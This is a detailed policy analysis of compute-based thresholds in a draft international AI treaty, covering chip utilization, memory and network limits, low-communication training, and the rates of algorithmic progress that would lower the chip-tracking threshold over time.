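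The same check shows that the draft treaty's assumption about speed is very optimistic. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilization in 8-bit, or about 990 TFLOP/s per H100. DeepSeek achieved 385 TFLOP/s on nearly identical chips, and NVIDIA's test on H100s achieved 368. At DeepSeek's speed, the 16 H100s that the draft allows outside monitored facilities would need about five years rather than two to reach 10^24 FLOP, and 188 days rather than 73 to reach the 10^23 cap on further training. This error is on the safe side for setting limits. However, the draft's cost estimates also assume 50% utilization in 8-bit, on B200s, so actual costs may be about twice as high.

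### Which value a verifier should use

The next table shows the baseline threshold at different levels of utilization, all measured against the 16-bit peak.

| Utilization | Threshold (TFLOP/s) | TPP | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 507 | Somewhat below Beam with stoppages |
| 20% | 16 | 254 | GPT-3 on V100s |
| 40% | 7.9 | 127 | DeepSeek-V3; Llama 3.1 405B |
| 55% | 5.8 | 92 | Somewhat above Pangu Ultra |
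| 100% | 3.2 | 51 | Shavit's assumption |

A hidden cluster of weak chips would probably achieve less than 40% of its rated speed. Its chips would have slower links and less memory than those in the published runs, and its operators couldn't ask the manufacturer for help. Beam's developers lost nearly a quarter of their time even with an on-call team and spare machines. If the aim were to predict what a hidden cluster would achieve, 20% would be a reasonable guess.

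For a threshold, underestimating utilization does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose the treaty assumes 20% utilization and tracks chips rated at 16 TFLOP/s or more. If a violator manages 40%, 10,000 chips just below that speed reach the cap in six months, and inspectors have no record of who bought them. If the treaty assumes 55% and the violator manages only 20%, the parties have tracked some chips unnecessarily. Utilization can also rise after the treaty is signed and the untracked chips are sold, because software can improve. Huawei's software improvements raised its utilization from 18.9% to 30.0%.

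A cautious verifier should therefore use about 55% for chips that train in 16-bit arithmetic. This is slightly above the best result for a full run in the evidence above, and it lowers the baseline threshold by only about a quarter, to 5.8 TFLOP/s. Shavit's figure of 100% would lower the threshold to 3.2 TFLOP/s, but no published run comes near that level, and guarding against one would mean tracking many more chips.

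Chips with fast 8-bit arithmetic need a lower threshold. Training on them might combine Huawei's 50% with the estimated 8-bit speed-up of 1.54, for an effective 77% of the 16-bit peak. The threshold for these chips would be 4.1 TFLOP/s, or a TPP of 66. If the drafters want a single threshold for all chips, this is the safer one.

These values include no special penalty for slow links or small memory. A verifier who can show that a type of chip has these limits could justify a lower utilization for it, but should then not subtract the same losses again elsewhere in the calculation.

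## Memory and network limits on combining weak chips

The formula for the coverage threshold counts only combined speed, so 125 chips at the baseline speed of 7.9 TFLOP/s are equivalent to one H100. Real clusters are slower than their combined speed implies, because a large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory and has to be split across many chips. These chips lose time exchanging data over links far slower than the circuits inside a chip. If weak chips lose most of their speed this way, a treaty could safely use a higher threshold than the formula gives.

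### How developers divide a training run

In each training step, the chips process a batch of tokens, calculate the gradients (one number per parameter, giving the direction and size of its next adjustment) and update the model. Developers divide this work among the chips in three main ways.

With data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process different parts of the batch. They average their gradients at the end of each training step, so every copy makes the same update.

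Pipeline parallelism splits a single copy of the model between chips by layer. A language model is a stack of layers, often about a hundred, and each layer works on the output of the one before. One chip holds the first few layers and sends its results to the chip that holds the next few. The gradients pass back through the same chips in reverse order.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several chips. Each chip multiplies part of the same matrix, and the chips combine their partial results several times per layer, so this method needs the fastest links.

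Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe how data centers match these methods to their networks. Chips inside one machine exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, while the links between machines carry tens. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside a machine and use the other two methods between machines. Meta combined all three methods to train Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 without tensor parallelism because its H800 chips have slower links than the H100.

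### How much memory a run at the cap needs

For any number of training operations, some balance between the size of the model and the amount of text gives the best result. DeepMind's Chinchilla research put it at about 20 tokens per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, a compute-optimal run of a model with N parameters takes

training FLOP = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, N is the square root of 10^24 / 120, or about 91 billion parameters, and the run uses 1.8 trillion tokens.

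A common training recipe needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Two bytes hold the parameter in 16-bit format and two hold its gradient. The other twelve hold a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages that the software uses to set the size of each adjustment. A model with 91 billion parameters therefore needs 1.46 TB. High-end gaming cards often have 24 GB, so at least 61 of them would have to share one copy of the model, and more in practice because the chips also store intermediate results.

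The memory needed for a compute-optimal training run grows with the square root of the compute cap. A run of 10^26 FLOP trains a model with about 913 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. This requires 14.6 TB of memory, or the combined capacity of at least 609 cards with 24 GB each.

These totals are small for a cluster of 10,000 chips. One copy of the smaller model would average 146 MB per chip, and one copy of the larger model about 1.5 GB. Total memory therefore rules out almost no hardware that is fast enough to matter. But the memory on each chip determines how many chips have to be closely linked to run each copy. With 24 GB cards, the baseline cluster could hold 163 copies of the smaller model, each spread over 61 cards.

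Training runs at the cap can need different amounts of memory. Many developers train smaller models on more text than the 20-to-1 rule suggests, which takes less memory for the same number of operations. Mixture-of-experts models take more, since the chips must store every parameter even though each token uses only a few. DeepSeek-V3, with a training run of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would need 10.7 TB at 16 bytes per parameter. Developers can also use fewer than 16 bytes per parameter. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes an early training run for a model with 100 billion parameters, divided into 16 pipeline stages on single A100s with 80 GB each. If the stages are equal, each chip has at most 12.8 bytes for each parameter it stores.

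### How fast the links must be

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, usually assume a batch of 4 million tokens. With that batch, each step in the baseline case takes about 69 seconds:

1. Operations per step: 6 × 91.3 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^6 = 2.19 × 10^18 FLOP
2. Useful speed of the cluster: 10,000 × 7.93 × 10^12 × 0.40 = 3.17 × 10^16 FLOP/s
3. Time per step: 2.19 × 10^18 / (3.17 × 10^16) = 69 seconds

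The run takes about 456,000 such steps, which fill the year.

The copies also have to average their gradients at every step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that each copy must receive about two numbers per parameter, one while the chips add up the gradients and one while they share out the result. At two bytes per number, that is 365 GB. Each copy needs a link of 42 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) to receive that much in 69 seconds. If a copy is spread over 61 cards and each card exchanges only the gradients for its own part, every card needs about 0.7 Gbit/s, less than an ordinary office network provides.

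The size of the model drops out of this calculation, because a larger model increases computation and communication equally:

break-even link speed per copy = bits per number × useful cluster speed / (3 × tokens per step)

The required link speed is thus proportional to the speed of the chips. Ten thousand H100s working on the same batch would finish their calculations in 0.55 seconds instead of 69, so each copy would need a link of about 5,300 Gbit/s to keep up. Because slower chips can use slower links, the ratio of bandwidth to computing speed matters more than bandwidth alone.

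The same ratio governs tensor parallelism. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate the smallest square block of a layer's matrix that a chip can work on without waiting for its network. The width of the block is

d = 4C / (3B)

where C is the number of multiply-add steps the chip performs per second and B is the number of values its link delivers per second. A chip with a hundredth of the speed and a hundredth of the bandwidth can use a block of the same width.

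Pipeline parallelism needs less network traffic. Suppose the model represents each token by 8,192 numbers between layers. Each of the 163 copies processes about 24,500 tokens per step, so it sends 0.4 GB forward and 0.4 GB back across each boundary between chips, compared with 6 GB of gradients per card. Larger models need less communication relative to computation, because doubling a layer's width doubles the data that crosses a boundary but quadruples the calculations on either side.

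The gradient exchange's effect on the coverage threshold depends on whether the software can run the exchange in the background. If it can do so completely, a 42 Gbit/s link does not raise the threshold. If the chips have to wait for each exchange, an 84 Gbit/s link would still use up half of each 69-second step, and the chips would need to be twice as fast, at 15.9 TFLOP/s. With a 420 Gbit/s link, the threshold would be 8.8 TFLOP/s. Below 42 Gbit/s, the exchanges alone would take more than a year, so no chip, however fast, could finish the run in time by this method.

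The next table repeats the calculation for a cap of 10^26 FLOP, with the baseline's 10,000 chips, one-year run and 40% utilization.

| | Cap of 10^24 FLOP | Cap of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 91 billion | 913 billion |
| Tokens | 1.8 trillion | 18 trillion |
| Memory for one copy | 1.46 TB | 14.6 TB |
| 24 GB cards for one copy | 61 | 609 |
| Coverage threshold | 7.9 TFLOP/s | 790 TFLOP/s |
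| Time per step | 69 seconds | 6.9 seconds |
| Break-even link per copy | 42 Gbit/s | 4,200 Gbit/s |
| Break-even link per 24 GB card | 0.7 Gbit/s | 7 Gbit/s |

Data-center networks can link enough V100s or H100s for a training run at the highest published cap, 10^27 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide a three-month run among a given number of chips. In it, utilization stays near its normal level up to about 3 × 10^27 FLOP on V100s and 2 × 10^28 on H100s. Above roughly 2 × 10^31, the run is impossible because the delays in sending even the smallest messages add up to more than three months. The model leaves out hardware failures, and its results are very sensitive to batch size and network delay, but the cap is below all of these limits.

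### The limit that batch size sets

A cluster can use more chips by adding copies of the model or by dividing each copy more finely. Adding copies leaves fewer tokens for each one, and that makes a pipeline inefficient. While the first piece of text travels down the pipeline, the later chips have nothing to do, and the earlier ones wait again at the end. With p stages and m pieces of text per copy, the share of time that the chips spend idle is

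(p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

A batch of 4 million tokens contains 977 texts of 4,096 tokens, or about six for each of the 163 copies in the baseline cluster. If the 61 cards that share a copy form one long pipeline, they are idle 60/66 (91%) of the time, which would raise the coverage threshold elevenfold, to 87 TFLOP/s. Eighty H100s have the same combined speed as the baseline cluster, but each copy needs only 19 of them, at 80 GB each. They hold four copies, each with 244 texts to process, and are idle only 7% of the time, so in this simple arrangement one H100 does far more training than the 125 weak chips that match its speed.

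Better engineering recovers most of the loss. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe schedules that nearly eliminate idle time if there are at least about twice as many pieces as stages. Tensor parallelism shortens the pipeline. Larger batches also help, and 4 million tokens is small by current standards. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of 63 million, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that size, the 61-stage pipeline would be idle 39% of the time even with the simple schedule, and the break-even link speed would fall from 42 to 2.7 Gbit/s per copy.

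Batches can't grow indefinitely without wasting work. The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the best direction for the next adjustment, and more tokens make the estimate more accurate, but with diminishing returns. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018:

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

When the batch is much smaller than the critical size, doubling it nearly doubles the progress per step. At the critical size, a step makes half the maximum possible progress. Doubling the batch from there raises this to two-thirds, so twice the computation per step yields only a third more progress.

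Researchers disagree about how quickly the critical batch size grows with training compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect it to grow with the sixth root, so a run with 100 times as many operations could use batches about 2.2 times as large. DeepSeek's researchers measured growth closer to the cube root, which would allow batches about 4.6 times as large. This difference alone raises the simulated limit for H100s from 2 × 10^28 FLOP to 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

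The critical batch size is a limited safeguard for a coverage threshold, because operations wasted on oversized batches still count toward the cap. A run that exceeds the cap this way breaks the treaty, even though it produces a weaker model than an efficient run with the same number of operations.

### Training with less communication

The 42 Gbit/s figure assumes that the copies exchange gradients after every step. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method Google researchers introduced in 2023, each copy instead trains independently, often for 30 to 500 steps. The copies then exchange the total change in their parameters, and the software applies a weighted average of those changes to the shared model. With an exchange every 30 steps, the break-even link speed for the baseline cluster falls to 1.4 Gbit/s per copy.

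The copies drift apart between exchanges, which could harm the model. Charles, Teston and colleagues measured this effect in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using one, two, four or eight copies that synchronized every 30 steps. They searched for the best settings at each size and compared the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with that of ordinary data-parallel training.

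With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model but only 1.1% higher for the largest. With two copies, it was slightly lower than in ordinary training once models reached 2.4 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues then used the trend to choose settings for a model with 10 billion parameters. Its loss was 0.19% lower than in ordinary training with two copies and 0.29% higher with four.

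They also simulated the network for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. With ordinary training, the chips need links of 127 Gbit/s to spend half their time computing and 324 Gbit/s to spend 95%. Synchronizing every 100 steps reduces these figures to 2 and 34 Gbit/s.

The penalty grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI interprets the results of Charles and colleagues to mean that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. By naive extrapolation, 10,000 copies would need six times as many operations as ordinary training to produce an equally good model. The same extrapolation gives a factor of 2.7 for the 163 copies of the baseline cluster, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would match an ordinary one of about 3.7 × 10^23. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since the penalty shrank as models grew and all the tested models were far smaller than 91 billion parameters.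 The penalty doesn't change the threshold, because the cap is on operations.

Later versions of the method also cope with unequal chips. In ordinary training, every chip waits for the slowest. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) let groups of chips train at their own pace while a central program merges whatever updates have arrived. They tested this on a mix of two generations of Google's chips, where the slowest groups trailed the fastest by 18% even before the researchers added further variation. The cluster did 84% of the work it was capable of when every group had to wait for the others and 100% when they didn't, and the resulting models were about equally good. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the new method used 88% of the cluster's capacity for useful work, compared with 58% for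 ordinary training that could continue on fewer chips after a failure and expand again later. Douillard and colleagues found no loss of quality in models of up to 9 billion parameters, using about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

### What the largest runs achieved

Several groups have used such methods to train full models over the public internet. Their networks are much slower than a single site's would be, so the results indicate how much speed a cluster might lose in a bad case.

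| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | – |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | up to 20 groups of 8 or more B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer cards |

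Training Covenant-72B took nearly half of the baseline cap of 10^24 FLOP. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that the groups of chips trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds communicating, over links limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. The software sent only the largest changes, in a 2-bit format, which compressed the data more than 146-fold. On standard tests, the model scores about as well as Llama 2 70B, though a few points lower on some. Meta trained Llama 2 70B in a data center in 2023 on nearly twice as much text.

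Lidin and colleagues report a "compute utilization" of 94.5%, meaning the share of time not spent on communication rather than the share of rated speed. Each group processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, which for a model of this size implies roughly 500 TFLOP/s per B200, or 22% of the chip's 16-bit peak. Most of the lost speed therefore comes from something other than the internet links.

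Pluralis-8B is the closest of these to a cluster of weak chips, although even its consumer cards are mostly well above 7.9 TFLOP/s. Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven pipeline stages and compressed the data passing between them about a hundredfold. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run. The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second. That is 4.2 tokens per second for every TFLOP/s of rated speed, or 63% of what a data-center cluster of H100s achieved per TFLOP/s. Utilization was about 22%, compared with 34% for the H100s. At this speed, the network would need more than three and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

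In smaller tests with a one-billion-parameter model, Avraham and colleagues found that training tolerated tenfold differences in speed between machines. Training got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging. Cruz reports a similar penalty for Orion-100B, which reached about 65% of data-center speed with more than 30% utilization. Both figures come from companies describing their own systems.

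If weak chips with slow links lose about a third of their speed, the baseline threshold rises from 7.9 to 12.6 TFLOP/s. The cautious 16-bit threshold, which assumes 55% utilization, rises from 5.8 to 9.2 TFLOP/s. These increases are at the high end for a cluster at a single site, since its chips could use an ordinary local network.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs over the internet have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, though at the end of 2025 they were still about a thousand times smaller than the largest data-center runs. At that rate, a run using twice as much compute as Covenant-72B, just under the baseline cap, would come about three months after it. Epoch AI expects shortages of willing participants and hardware to limit further growth more than bandwidth does.

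Developers could also link large data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. A verifier should therefore assume that separate hidden sites can contribute to one run, and use their combined capacity in the formula.

### Whether the coverage rule needs a second criterion

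A treaty could cover a chip only if it meets the speed threshold and a second condition, such as a minimum amount of memory or a minimum link speed. Inspectors would then have fewer chips to track, which matters when the speed threshold is as low as 7.9 TFLOP/s.

The first US export controls on AI chips, issued in October 2022, were a rule of this kind and applied only to chips with both high computing speed and fast links. NVIDIA then sold the H800, which had slower links, in China until the revised rule of October 2023 dropped the link condition. DeepSeek still trained V3 on H800s at about the same utilization as Meta achieved for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, though the slower links meant more work for DeepSeek's engineers.

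A second condition, on memory or links, would also exempt few chips in the cases where it seems most justified. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the memory and link requirements are substantial, but the threshold is about 790 TFLOP/s, and chips that fast have large memories and fast links because their buyers need them. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the threshold covers many kinds of weak chip whose memories and links vary widely, but the requirements are so low that most of these chips would meet them and stay covered. A link condition strict enough to exempt many chips would work only if software didn't improve, and low-communication methods have already cut the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold.

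Speed should therefore remain the only condition for tracking a chip. Slow links are better treated as a modest reduction in utilization, and only for hardware types where tests have confirmed the loss. Memory is more useful in a rule about clusters. That rule could apply to any cluster that exceeds a limit on either total speed or total memory, so including memory would widen coverage instead of narrowing it.

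## How algorithmic progress lowers the threshold over time

OpenAI used about the same number of operations to train GPT-3 in 2020 and gpt-oss-20b in 2025. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's February 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so a treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have allowed both runs. Better algorithms and training data allow more capable models to be trained under a fixed cap, but they don't change how fast a cluster reaches the cap, so they don't change the coverage threshold.

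If the parties want the cap to keep ruling out the same capabilities, they have to lower it. Suppose the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r every year. To hold capability constant, the cap after t years must be

cap(t) = cap(0) / r^t

The coverage threshold is proportional to the cap. If the number of hidden chips, their utilization and the run length stay the same, then

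threshold(t) = threshold(0) / r^t

Published estimates of r run from below 2 to about 60.

### How researchers estimate r

The most often quoted estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who collected data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula in which a model's error at predicting text falls as its parameters and training tokens increase, and they let each parameter and token count for more every year. The fit gave an r of about 3 for pre-training, the main training run on a large body of text before fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, also from a 2024 study.

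*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many tests into one capability scale. Its main method assumes that a model's score is a multiple of the logarithm of its training compute, plus a constant for the quality of the model's methods. The slope comes from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama family, and the growth of the constant over time gives r. Epoch AI lists the result as 6, a little below the ninefold rate used earlier for run lengths. A more direct method in the same paper is to find later models that match an earlier score with less compute. Its central result is 10, but single comparisons range from 2 to 400.

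MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, applies this direct method to more models, released between 2023 and 2025. For a given score on an index of ten tests, Scher found each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The slope of the line gives r for that score. Across scores, the median r was 16 and a weighted average was about 60. As a check, Scher compared two Qwen models from Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The later one scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies an r of roughly 40.

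Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that developers may tune newer models to the tests, and that reasoning models earn part of their score by computing for longer when they answer. One also argued that the method is unreliable because the yearly factors for single scores in Scher's detailed results ranged from about 1.2 to more than 19,000. Scher expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The critic's forecast for the same test implied a factor of about 13, so the two forecasts were fairly close despite the disagreement about the method. Both concerned the performance of a DeepSeek model trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the draft treaty's cap. Under either forecast, matching that performance a year later would take less than a third of the compute allowed by the cap.

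| Estimate | Method | r per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Formula fitted to models from 2012 to 2023 | 3 (95% interval 1.5–64, with updated data) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Formula fitted to test scores | 6 (2–50 across model families) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Least compute used to match earlier scores | 10 (2–400) |
| MIRI | Least compute used to match earlier scores | 16 (median) to 60 (weighted average) |
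| Epoch AI | Ho's judgment of all the evidence | 10 (80% interval 2–50) |

Some of the disagreement is about what r means. Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly others can match a capability after someone has reached it. Catch-up is sped up partly by training small models on the output of larger ones. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. If a cap is meant to stop people from matching today's best models, r should therefore be the catch-up rate, unless the treaty also counts the larger model's training, as Aguirre's would. For a cap meant to prevent something that no model can do yet, r should be the rate of progress at the frontier, which is probably lower because there is no stronger model to learn from, but is harder to measure.

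### Whether progress continues when training runs stop growing

The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A treaty would stop that growth, so it matters whether efficiency gains depended on it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this with small models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements had saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total saving of a factor of about 22, but the improvements together saved only a factor of about 8.

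They then compared LSTMs, an older network design, with the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from about sixfold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to training runs of 2023, the total gain since 2012 is 3,360-fold, or an r of 2.1. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the switch to the Transformer and from the balance between model size and text that the Chinchilla research recommended. (Ho and colleagues' total for the same period was 22,000-fold. Spread over eleven years that is 2.5 a year, so the two studies are closer than 2.1 and 3 suggest.)

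If this is right, much of the measured progress came from using two ideas in ever larger runs. Someone who already trains Transformers can't gain from switching to them. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, might slow algorithmic progress substantially. Researchers confined to small runs might also overlook ideas that help only in large ones.

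A verifier shouldn't rely too heavily on this conclusion, because it extrapolates very far from experiments that used less than 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the baseline cap. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the year before its review although training compute hardly grew, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that progress continues by a factor of about 1.6 a year with data and model size held fixed. A cap would probably lower r, but there is little reason to expect r to fall to 1.

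### Why falling prices are a different measure

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. It would be a mistake to use this figure as r, because it measures the cost of running a finished model rather than training one. At r = 13, a threshold falls a hundredfold in 1.8 years, compared with 4.2 years at r = 3.

Prices also fall because chips get cheaper and sellers compete. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, but only about threefold after adjusting for hardware and competition. That threefold gain is in running models rather than training them. Developers often lower the price of an answer by training a small model on extra text, which raises the training compute. In Scher's Qwen comparison, the later model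 took a tenth of the training compute but was more expensive to run because it wrote much longer answers.

### What different rates do to the threshold

The next table applies the formula to the baseline cluster's thresholds, which are 790 TFLOP/s under a cap of 10^26 FLOP and 7.9 TFLOP/s under a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

| r per year | 790 TFLOP/s after five years | 7.9 TFLOP/s after five years | Years until a hundredfold fall |
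|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 213 | 2.1 | 17.6 |
| 1.5 | 104 | 1.0 | 11.4 |
| 2.1 | 19 | 0.19 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.033 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.0079 | 0.00008 | 2.0 |

At r = 3, a treaty that began by tracking only chips nearly as fast as an H100 would, after five years, need to track chips less than half as fast as the baseline threshold. A hundredfold fall in the threshold takes about four years at r = 3 but more than seventeen at r = 1.3.

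As algorithms improve, detection from outside soon stops being useful. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 8,000 H100s for a year, which is close to the size that satellites can be expected to find if nobody hides the site. At r = 3, the same capability needs about 2,700 H100s a year later and 80 after 4.2 years. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude, without using a formula, that finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Tracking new chips and supervising known sites remain effective longer.

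If money limits the size of the hidden cluster, cheaper hardware adds to the effect of algorithmic progress. Scher and Thiergart estimate that operations per dollar grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year. With r = 3, the cost of reaching a given capability then falls by a factor of 3.9 a year. By the estimate used earlier, hardware for a 10^26 FLOP run cost about $360 million. After five years of both trends, hardware for the same capability would cost about $400,000.

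### Sudden jumps and further training

A smooth rate hides the way progress arrives. Gundlach and colleagues find long periods of small refinements between rare changes of design. Scher and colleagues cite Ho's 2024 study for a 7.2-fold gain from the Transformer, or almost two years of progress at r = 3. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same study for a gain of 60 and estimate 77 themselves at the training sizes of 2017, which would be about four years of progress. If a jump of size J occurs, the threshold becomes

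threshold(t) = threshold(0) / (J × r^t)

A 7.2-fold jump in algorithmic efficiency would cut the baseline threshold from 7.9 to 1.1 TFLOP/s, and a 77-fold jump would cut it to 0.10 TFLOP/s. Scher and colleagues worry most about jumps in methods that use fine-tuning or extra computation when the model answers, because there might be little warning. They also think an approach other than deep learning would likely need far less compute, in which case the cap would offer little protection.

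Evidence is scarcest for further training of existing models. Epoch AI's review estimates that individual improvements of this kind gave gains equivalent to using 5 to 30 times the training compute, and that the first reasoning models gave the equivalent of about ten times the compute on some tests. But developers publish too little about these later stages of training for anyone to estimate a trend. The draft treaty caps further training of older models at 10^23 FLOP, which gave a threshold of 0.79 TFLOP/s. If one new technique achieved the same result with a tenth of that compute, the threshold would fall to 0.079 TFLOP/s, even though the cap on new models and its rate of decline had not changed.

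### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Between August and October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the pace of model improvement at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised the evaluators. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, mostly by helping human researchers, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

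Doubling the pace of progress squares r, because two years of improvement then happen in one. If METR's result carried over fully to training efficiency, an r of 3 would become 9, and a hundredfold fall would take 2.1 years instead of 4.2. The result may not carry over, since METR studied one company and a particular kind of task. Other evidence is compatible with a speed-up but doesn't isolate its cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

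The pace of algorithmic progress could also keep rising. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, which is roughly the situation a chip treaty would create. In the model, acceleration sustains itself only if AI learns to do more kinds of research tasks and also gets enough extra research out of each chip. The second condition is stricter and requires each doubling of research effort to at least double efficiency. The paper's central estimate is 1.07 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Acceleration was self-sustaining in 49% of the simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

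Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, and Epoch AI expects compute shortages to hold back such acceleration. A treaty would make those shortages worse. But the draft treaty allows people to keep running existing models, so any research those models can do would remain possible on chips inspectors already know about.

### Limits on research and the objections to them

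Scher and colleagues pair their cap with a ban on research that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification. They note that at r = 3, the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor also shrinks by a factor of three each year. Their limit of 16 H100s would drop below a single H100 after two and a half years, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

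Inspectors would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, all of which predate the agreement. A new method in such a run would be evidence of forbidden research. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would have no such check, and MIRI admits to gambling that no secret discovery will make them dangerous.

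The drafters concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Tracking scientists and questioning them about their work gives governments a power they could abuse, and Scher and colleagues offer only safeguards such as narrow legal authority and multilateral control. It is also hard to define which research to restrict. If better data drives much of the progress, as Epoch AI suspects, a ban on new algorithms would miss that progress, while a ban on improving data would restrict a lot of ordinary work.

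Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, supports research limits but lists several ways they could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments could refuse inspectors access to classified programs, and even an honest government would struggle to prove that it had none. If AI systems could do the research themselves, monitoring human researchers would achieve far less. Barnett still thinks some limits would be necessary for any pause of more than a few months, and considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. The best argument for the limits is that a government can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary, but can't withdraw a method once people know it.

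Gundlach and colleagues' findings weaken the case somewhat, because the cap might itself slow research, but they don't eliminate it. Even an r of 2.1 cuts the threshold fortyfold in five years.

### The dispute over 16 or 64 H100s

An online commenter on the draft treaty objected that its limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters was too strict. The largest known training runs used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 50% utilization and 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, 16 H100s would need

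5 × 10^26 / (0.5 × 16 × 10^15) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds

or about 1,980 years. Since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the commenter proposed a limit that would keep an unmonitored cluster from matching them for 50 years. Allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, the target becomes 5 × 10^25 FLOP:

5 × 10^25 / (0.5 × 10^15 × 1.58 × 10^9 seconds) = 63

The commenter rounded this to 64 H100s. One of the treaty's drafters replied that most of the difference came from the two sides starting with different caps, 10^24 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The drafter also recommended counting 8-bit speed, which doubles what each chip can do.

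Using the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in the commenter's calculation confirms the reply. Reaching the cap in fifty years would take 1.3 H100s with no allowance for better algorithms, and about an eighth of an H100 with the tenfold allowance. By the commenter's standard, 16 chips would be far too many. On the drafters' assumptions, 64 H100s would reach the cap in six months.

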